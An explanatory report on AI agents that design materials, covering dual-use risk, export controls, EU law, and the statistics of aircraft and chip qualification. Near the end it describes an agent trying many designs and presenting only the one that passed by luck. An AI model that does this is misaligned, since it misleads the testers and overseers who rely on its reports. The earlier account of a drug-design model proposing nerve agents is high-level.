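Before leaving a laboratory unattended, its operators should write down what could go wrong and what would prevent it. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* calls for a formal safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. For a laboratory with mobile robots, the safety case would have to cover fire. Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chemist Eye* that the robots' lithium batteries could make a fire worse, and their monitoring system uses infrared cameras to look for fires.

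### When the user asks for something harmful

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) showed that a program for designing medicines could also design poisons. The research began as a thought experiment, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). The program proposed the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many unfamiliar molecules that it predicted would be toxic.

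Nobody made any of these molecules, so they remained at the "computed" stage of evidence. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) notes that making such compounds takes expertise, specialised equipment and controlled ingredients that most non-state groups don't have, but warns that these barriers don't justify complacency. An automated laboratory could supply some of the missing skill and equipment. Turner makes a similar point about AutoDNA, although people still had to prepare its chemicals and fix some of its equipment failures. The work did not show that a novice could do anything dangerous with it.

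Operational limits offer little protection against harmful designs, which can use permitted temperatures and quantities. The Toronto system checks that an action is authorised but doesn't check whether the chemistry is hazardous. Restricting what the laboratory stocks helps more, because a robot can't make a compound without the ingredients. The agent should therefore need a person's approval to order chemicals.

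A model should also refuse harmful requests, but the wording of a request for a material often reveals little about its intended use. A ceramic that withstands great heat and lets radio waves through could cover a missile's radar or the antenna of a spacecraft returning to Earth. Refusing every such request would turn away many honest engineers, while accepting them all would mean relying entirely on users' honesty. The company that provides the agent should therefore find out who its customers are and what they intend to build, as suppliers of dangerous chemicals often must.

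### When a design is an export

Governments already control the export of some advanced materials and of the technical information needed to make them. Many countries base their control lists on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement to coordinate export controls on weapons and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department handles most dual-use goods and the State Department handles military ones.

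The lists often define a material by its performance. One entry covers niobium alloys, made from certain powders, that last at least 10,000 hours at 800 °C under a stress of 400 megapascals. An engine maker might well give an agent a target like that. If the agent succeeded, both the alloy and its recipe could be subject to controls, even if the agent had never seen the list.

Ten thousand hours of testing takes about 14 months, so nobody could confirm by direct measurement that a new alloy qualified until long after the agent proposed it. It isn't always clear how the rules apply to an untested prediction. The cautious approach is to treat the work as controlled once a user enters a target above the threshold.

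Sharing information can count as an export even if no object crosses a border. Under American rules, showing controlled technical data to a foreign colleague inside the United States may require a licence. A company could break these rules by sending a controlled recipe to a language model on a server abroad, or by letting engineers in another country read the agent's logs. A company that trains its next model on one customer's data would also have to make sure the model doesn't reveal it to another customer.

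The rules generally exempt published information and basic research intended for publication. An agent can therefore usually use public papers freely, but if it combines them into a new recipe that the company keeps secret, that recipe is not public information.

Work for defence customers raises these questions before the agent has designed anything, because even the specifications may be controlled. The temperature and permittivity required of a radome can reveal how fast a missile flies and which frequencies its radar uses. A company may therefore need a separate copy of the agent for such work, with servers and staff that the rules permit.

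### Which European laws apply?

The EU has two main laws that could govern an agent running laboratory equipment, but both have exemptions for research and military work.

| Law | Research exemption | Military exemption | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development | AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | High-risk rules from December 2027 or August 2028 |
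| Machinery Regulation | Machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories | Machinery specially designed for military or police purposes | 20 January 2027 |

The AI Act's research exemption could cover an agent that a university builds for its own experiments, but not a general language model such as Claude or GPT, which companies sell for many other purposes. The model's developer therefore still has duties under the Act. Even without the exemption, the Act would probably require little of a typical design agent, since materials research is not on its list of high-risk uses.

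The European Union's Machinery Regulation may matter more. It exempts research machinery only if the machinery is both specially designed for research and intended for temporary use. A rig that a laboratory builds for one project may qualify. A standard robotic arm or deposition tool sold to many customers probably doesn't, even if a university buys it. Using an ordinary laboratory robot to make a material for a missile doesn't exempt the robot either.

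DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from Germany's accident insurers, explains that manufacturers must follow the old Machinery Directive until 19 January 2027 and the new regulation from the next day. Under the new regulation, a machine with self-evolving or autonomous behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. These requirements resemble the limits on the deposition tool, but they concern the machine's safety rather than the choice of experiment.

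In 2026, the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* changed how the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation fit together. The AI Act would otherwise have imposed its own technical duties on high-risk AI in machinery. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the requirements for such AI will now appear only in the Machinery Regulation, and that the European Commission still has to write them. According to EUROGIP, manufacturers will in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but developers don't yet know exactly what the new requirements will be.

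A laboratory that connects an agent to a machine it already owns should also check whether this is a "substantial modification" under the Machinery Regulation, because whoever makes one takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. A digital change counts if the manufacturer did not plan for it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and the machine then needs new protective devices that alter its safety controls. Connecting an agent is less likely to count if the agent sends requests through the existing controls and leaves the interlocks alone.

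Ordinary workplace law still applies to exempt research equipment. European employers must assess the risks to their staff, whether a person or an agent chose the experiment. In the United States, the federal laboratory standard requires employers to state in writing which operations need prior approval. A laboratory could use that document to list which of an agent's requests a person must approve.

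## What must a new material or device pass before it is used in a chip or an aircraft?

Before engineers use a new alloy in landing gear or a new insulator in a processor, someone must show that ordinary production gives it the same properties every time. One excellent laboratory sample is weak evidence of that. Aircraft qualification establishes a strength value that designers may use to calculate how thick a part must be. Chip qualification consists mostly of stress tests that several hundred parts must survive. Both sets of rules are older than language-model agents and apply equally to all designers.

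### Design values for aircraft

In the United States, *Material strength properties and material design values* (eCFR, 14 CFR 25.613) requires the manufacturer of a large aeroplane to test enough material to set a *design value*, the strength that its engineers may assume. If the failure of one part would cause the structure to fail, 99% of the material must be at least as strong as the design value, but 90% is enough if other parts would safely take over the load. In both cases the manufacturer needs 95% confidence, which means that an unusually strong set of specimens should lead it to set the value too high no more than one time in 20.

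The tests count only if the material meets an approved specification, so the manufacturer has to settle the production process first. The FAA's *Material Strength Properties and Material Design Values* (2003), the American regulator's guidance on the rule, says that specimens should come from production processes, so a metal sample from a small laboratory furnace doesn't qualify, even if it has the right composition.

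The specification can be very detailed. ESTCP's *Development of Ferrium S53 High-Strength, Corrosion-Resistant Steel* (2009), a report from a US defence programme that tests environmental technology, lists seven heat-treatment steps for one landing-gear steel. In one step, the steel is held at 501 ± 7 °C for about three hours. It then cools in oil and is held at −73 °C or below for an hour.

American manufacturers have traditionally taken design values for metals from a handbook, now called MMPDS. For a value at the 99% or 90% level, MMPDS (2015) requires at least 100 tests on metal from ten heats and ten lots. A heat is the metal from one melt, and a lot is a group of pieces that go through the later steps together.

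Ten heats are necessary because specimens from the same heat, or melt, tend to resemble one another. Suppose half of the variance in an alloy's strength is between heats and half is within them. A hundred specimens from a single heat would then give an estimate of average strength only about as precise as one from two independent specimens, while a hundred spread over ten heats would be equivalent to about 18. Thorough testing of one batch in a robotic laboratory would therefore reveal little about the next batch.

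### Why 29 specimens, or 299

The simplest way to set a design value is to test some specimens and use the lowest result. This value is too high for the 90% level only if every specimen happens to come from the strongest 90% of the material. The chance of that is 0.9 for one specimen and 0.9<sup>*n*</sup> for *n* independent specimens:

- 28 specimens: 0.9<sup>28</sup> ≈ 0.052
- 29 specimens: 0.9<sup>29</sup> ≈ 0.047

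The second figure is below 5%, so 29 specimens give 95% confidence. For the 99% level, the same calculation gives 0.99<sup>299</sup> ≈ 0.0495, so the laboratory needs 299 specimens.

MMPDS accepts 100 tests instead of 299 if the strengths fit a known statistical distribution. For a bell curve, the calculation is

design value = average − *k* × standard deviation

where *k* depends on the number of specimens. At the 99% level, *k* is 3.98 for ten specimens and 2.68 for 100, and it would fall to 2.33 with unlimited testing. If an alloy averages 1,000 megapascals with a standard deviation of 20, ten specimens support a design value of 920 and 100 support 946. The extra tests don't make the metal any stronger, but they let engineers use slightly less of it.

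A consistent alloy can be more useful than one with a higher average strength. An alloy that averages 1,050 megapascals across 100 specimens, with a standard deviation of 50, has a design value of only 916. An agent that ranks candidates by predicted average strength would still put it ahead of a more consistent alloy with a lower average and a higher design value.

Battelle's handbook *Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization (MMPDS)* (2024) also contains provisional values, which it labels "S-basis" if they have too few data, or too poor a fit, for the full 99% standard. The aviation rule provides another way around a shortage of data. A manufacturer may use a higher design value if it tests a specimen of each individual item before use. That could suit a few expensive parts but would be impractical for thousands of brackets.

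### From specimens to whole parts

A strong specimen doesn't guarantee a strong part, because parts have holes, joints and corners where stress concentrates. Engineers therefore test larger and larger pieces, from small specimens to joints and panels and finally a complete wing or landing gear. Each level can reveal failures that smaller pieces could not.

This matters especially for composites, such as carbon fibres in a plastic resin, which can split between layers. The handbook for composites is CMH-17, formerly a military one. Under the FAA guidance, design values for composites must account for temperature and moisture, including the most extreme conditions in operation. A wing flap on the ground, for example, absorbs heat from the sun and the black runway below. The tests can take years. Chavez-Salas (2025) added the second and third phases of data to a statistical report on one carbon-fibre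 composite more than three years after the first phase.

Printed metal is even harder to cover in a handbook, because its strength depends largely on the printer. Battelle's *Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization (MMPDS) Handbook* (2026) has a separate volume for such materials. That volume explains how to generate and analyse the data but doesn't yet contain any material properties. A company that wanted to fly a printed part designed by an agent would probably have to establish its own design values for its own machines.

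### Stress tests for chips

Before a chipmaker tests a new material's reliability, it has to decide whether to let the material into the factory. Factories commonly limit unwanted metals to about 10<sup>10</sup> atoms per square centimetre of wafer at the most sensitive steps, or roughly one for every 70,000 silicon atoms on the surface. Potassium and sodium are particularly troublesome because their ions drift through silicon dioxide and change the voltage at which a transistor switches. One of the memory materials that Vals AI's agents proposed, KV[Cr(CN)<sub>6</sub>], contains potassium.

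Manufacturers can sometimes use an element that contaminates chips. Copper harms transistors, for example, but manufacturers use it for wiring by surrounding it with a barrier layer and reserving separate equipment for it. They accepted this expense because copper conducts much better than the aluminium it replaced. A new dielectric must also stick to the layers next to it and survive the polishing, etching and heating that follow. A design-rule check covers only the shapes in the layout, so passing it doesn't show that a material meets any of these requirements.

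The finished chip then goes through stress tests. The usual baseline is *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2025) from JEDEC, the semiconductor industry's standards body. Typical tests expose chips to heat, humidity, high voltage and repeated temperature changes, so that failures that might otherwise take years occur within weeks.

A common sample is 77 chips from each of three production lots, or 231 in all, with no failures allowed. If 1% of all such chips would fail the test, the chance that 231 would all pass is

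0.99<sup>231</sup> ≈ 0.098

This is just under 10%, so a test with no failures supports a failure rate below 1% with 90% confidence. The calculation is the same as for the aircraft alloy, so 95% confidence would again require 299 chips. Some tests use more chips, such as the 693 in a Qualcomm qualification table that went through simulated soldering without a failure. That result supports a failure rate below about 0.33% for that test, at 90% confidence.

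The 1% refers to failures during the test, not during the product's life. To convert one to the other, engineers need the failure rate per hour. Chen (2023), in a NASA electronics workshop, gives its upper limit after a test with no failures as

−ln *α* ÷ (number of parts × hours)

where *α* is 0.1 for 90% confidence. For 231 chips tested for 1,000 hours, the limit is about one failure per 100,000 hours. At that rate, more than half of the chips would fail within ten years of continuous use.

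The test is more reassuring than this because it runs hot, often at 125 °C, and heat speeds up many kinds of failure. A standard formula for the speed-up is

exp[ (*E* ÷ *k*<sub>B</sub>) × (1 ÷ *T*<sub>use</sub> − 1 ÷ *T*<sub>test</sub>) ]

with both temperatures in kelvin. The activation energy *E* measures how strongly a failure process depends on temperature, and engineers often assume 0.7 eV. For a chip that normally runs at 55 °C, the speed-up is then about 78, and the test supports a ten-year failure rate of about 1.1%.

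For a new dielectric, nobody knows *E* in advance. If the insulator breaks down by a process with an *E* of 0.4 eV, the speed-up is only 12-fold, and the same clean result would be compatible with 7% of the chips failing within ten years. To find *E*, the chipmaker has to test parts at several temperatures until they fail, which takes longer than counting how many pass.

### What military use adds

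JEDEC's baseline is not intended for military equipment, car engine compartments or aircraft electronics in uncontrolled environments, according to Document Center's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits*. The US military certifies both the production line and the chips under its own specification, MIL-PRF-38535. Military chips usually have to work from −55 to 125 °C. Manufacturers screen every chip rather than a sample, typically by running each one hot for about 160 hours to expose early failures. Chips for satellites and nuclear weapons also need radiation tests.

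The military also requires structural parts to be approved for each aircraft. A new landing-gear steel with published design values still had to satisfy the office responsible for the A-10 attack aircraft, because no other landing gear had used it. *Ferrium S53 LG Update* (Kuehmann, 2008) lists a fatigue test to a military standard, a test at the highest load expected in service, and then a trial on a flying aircraft.

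### Ferrium S53

The history of the steel Ferrium S53 is one of the best records of how much computer design can shorten qualification. QuesTek Innovations, a company in Illinois, designed it with computer models long before language-model agents existed. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture calls it the first fully computer-designed and flight-qualified material to fly.

The Air Force wanted to replace 300M, a very strong landing-gear steel that rusts easily and so needs a coating of cadmium, a toxic metal. In one set of 2,858 scrapped landing-gear parts, 64% had been scrapped because of corrosion. QuesTek aimed for a stainless steel as strong as 300M and as resistant to corrosion as 15-5PH, a weaker stainless steel.

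| Property | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimate strength, the most stress it can bear | At least 1,930 megapascals | Design value of 1,930, average of 1,986 |
| Yield strength, the stress at which it bends permanently | At least 1,586 megapascals | Design value of 1,469, average of 1,551 |
| Stress needed to grow a crack in salt water | Over 2.5 times that of 300M | 3 to 4 times |
| Fatigue | Similar to 300M | Similar or better |
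| Corrosion | Similar to 15-5PH | Slightly deeper pits |

ESTCP considers the missed yield target minor because engineers size most landing gear by ultimate strength. That is a fair judgement, but S53 may not suit the parts that depend on yield strength.

QuesTek's models calculated which phases form at each temperature and how fast. The designers used the models to find a composition and heat treatment that would fill the steel with tiny, hard carbide particles while leaving enough chromium to form a protective oxide. FlightGlobal reported that QuesTek developed the steel in under a year for $100,000 and that the first melt met about 90% of the specification. The full timeline in *Computational Materials Design* (Olson, 2011) is much longer.

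| Stage | Dates | What modelling contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Find a composition that meets the mechanical goals | December 1999 to June 2002 | Fewer trial alloys |
| Move to production-sized ingots | June 2002 to January 2005 | Simulations of how large ingots solidify and how to even out their composition |
| Make enough heats for design values | January 2005 to April 2008 | An early prediction of the design value |
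| Test landing gear and get approvals | April 2008 to August 2010 | Apparently little |
| Install the part and fly | November to December 2010 | None |

The first flight took place on a T-38 training jet on 17 December 2010, eleven years after the project began. Even if the models had produced the final composition on the first day, the remaining stages would have taken eight and a half years.

Modelling did help after the first stage. The ESTCP report says that earlier stainless steels had reached the required strength only in small batches. QuesTek simulated large ingots in advance. It also calculated how 1,000 small variations in composition would affect the steel, which took 12 minutes on an ordinary computer of the time. Even so, the fourth production heat was out of specification, and the producer scrapped it in September 2006. The eleventh heat, finished in November 2007, brought the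 number of good heats to the ten that MMPDS requires.

The company's next landing-gear steel, Ferrium M54, followed a similar pattern. According to CINDAS (2017), QuesTek settled on a composition within a year of starting in 2007, but the steel did not get its MMPDS design values until December 2013. NIST, the US standards institute, found that the work had slowed because it was hard to fit small production runs into steelmakers' schedules. A better design agent would not have shortened that wait.

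A material can pass qualification and still not be bought. SERDP-ESTCP, the Pentagon's environmental research programmes, report that S53 pistons went through 19 months and more than 500 landings on a T-38, and resisted cracking and fatigue better than the conventional steel 4340. But the Air Force chose redesigned 4340 pistons for the aircraft. The announcement gives no reason, though cost may have contributed, since S53 parts cost an estimated 40% to 80% more than equivalent parts in 300M steel.

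### How a simulation earns credit as evidence

Grabowski (2014) reports that QuesTek also predicted S53's design value for ultimate strength using data from three heats, before the rest had been made, and that later experiments confirmed the prediction. If regulators accepted such predictions, a manufacturer could avoid years of production runs.

The MMPDS guidelines do not exclude other analytical procedures that a manufacturer can substantiate, according to GlobalSpec's *Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization*, and the FAA will consider other methods too. The S53 prediction succeeded, but it covered one property of one steel, and the handbook's values still came from ten heats. Its success is better evidence that prediction would work for a similar steel than for a ceramic.

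Engineers check a simulation in two ways. *Verification* tests whether the program solves its equations correctly, for example by rerunning it on a finer grid. *Validation* tests whether the equations match reality. A density functional theory (DFT) calculation can pass verification and still give the wrong band gap.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes standards for both checks. Its standard for fluid flow and heat transfer, V&V 20, compares a simulated value with a measured one and combines the uncertainties:

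uncertainty = √(numerical² + inputs² + measurement²)

Suppose a simulation gives a dielectric film a thermal conductivity of 26 watts per metre-kelvin and a laboratory measures 21. If the three uncertainties are 1, 2 and 2, the combined uncertainty is 3. The simulation is therefore probably too high by 2 to 8, after allowing for errors in the inputs and the measurement. An agent using this simulation should not claim that a similar film with a predicted value of 22 would exceed 20.

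NASA's standard for simulations, NASA-STD-7009, grew out of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During the flight, engineers assessed a foam strike using a program calibrated on pieces of debris hundreds of times smaller. The standard rates a simulation from 0 to 4 on several factors, such as validation, the quality of its inputs and its record in earlier use. NASA can then set the ratings it requires according to how much a decision depends on the simulation and what would happen if the simulation were wrong.

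Under this approach, a fairly crude simulation is good enough to choose which ten powders to make, because a mistake wastes only a few experiments, but it would be unacceptable as the only evidence for a landing gear. The rating should take into account the record of an agent's earlier predictions and their measured outcomes, but not the agent's confidence in its result.

### Does it matter who designed it?

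For the properties that a test measures, it doesn't matter whether a person or an agent chose the alloy. The aviation rule doesn't mention the designer, and 100 good results from ten heats support an agent's alloy exactly as well as a metallurgist's. But a test covers only certain failures, and how a design was found can affect how likely the others are.

Engineers write tests mainly for failures they have already seen. Aircraft makers have used the aluminium alloy 7075 since the 1940s, and its strength is well documented. Yet Battelle's *Highlight of Changes in MMPDS-2025, Volume I* (2025) records the removal of thick 7075 sheet and plate in one family of heat treatments because of stress-corrosion cracking, in which a corrosive environment and a steady load together crack the metal. Quick strength tests can't detect this problem.

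Tests for slow damage can mislead. In salt-fog and beach tests, S53 looked more corroded than 15-5PH, but its pits were only slightly deeper. ESTCP calls such accelerated tests "notoriously unreliable" and says only service experience would show whether the difference mattered.

JEDEC recognises the problem in its guidance on chips soldered to circuit boards. According to GlobalSpec's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of and Failure Mechanisms Associated with Assembled Solid State Surface-Mount*, the people running each qualification should look for "new and unique failure mechanisms" and adapt the tests to them. This applies to any unfamiliar design, including a human one, but an agent that searches for unusual materials will produce them more often and may not be able to explain why they work. QuesTek could explain that S53 yields early because a little of its softer phase transforms under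 stress. Without such an explanation, an engineer has less idea which extra tests to run.

An optimiser also tends to use up margins that the tests don't measure. Suppose a chip test allows a current to drift by up to 10% over 1,000 hours. A cautious design drifts by 5% and an optimised one by 9.5%, so both pass. If a later change at the factory increases drift by a tenth, the cautious design still passes at 5.5%, but the optimised one fails at 10.45%.

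A pass alone doesn't show how far a part exceeded the requirement. One remedy is to continue some tests until the parts break and report the margin. Design World reports that an S53 piston lasted more than ten lifetimes in a laboratory rig when the requirement was four.

The third difficulty is that a bad design can pass by luck. A chip design with a true failure rate of 2% has only a 0.94% chance of getting 231 parts through a test without a failure. But if an agent submits 100 such designs, the chance that at least one passes is about 61%. A designer who presents only that one has a genuine test report for a chip that still has a 2% failure rate.

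Human teams can do this too, but they rarely have 100 finished designs to try, and the expense of full qualification also discourages it. The risk is greater in earlier, cheaper tests, where a robotic laboratory can try hundreds of candidates and send forward only the successful ones.

The correction is surprisingly cheap if the tester knows how many designs the agent tried. With a single design, 230 parts without a failure are enough to support a failure rate below 1% at 90% confidence. With 100 designs, the tester can divide the permitted 10% risk among them and require

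ln 0.001 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 688 parts

from each, which is only three times as many. Alternatively, the tester can repeat the original test on new lots of the winning design. A design with a 2% failure rate would again have less than a 1% chance of passing. Either way, the earlier failures have to stay in the record, because a tester who sees only the winner can't tell how many designs the agent tried.
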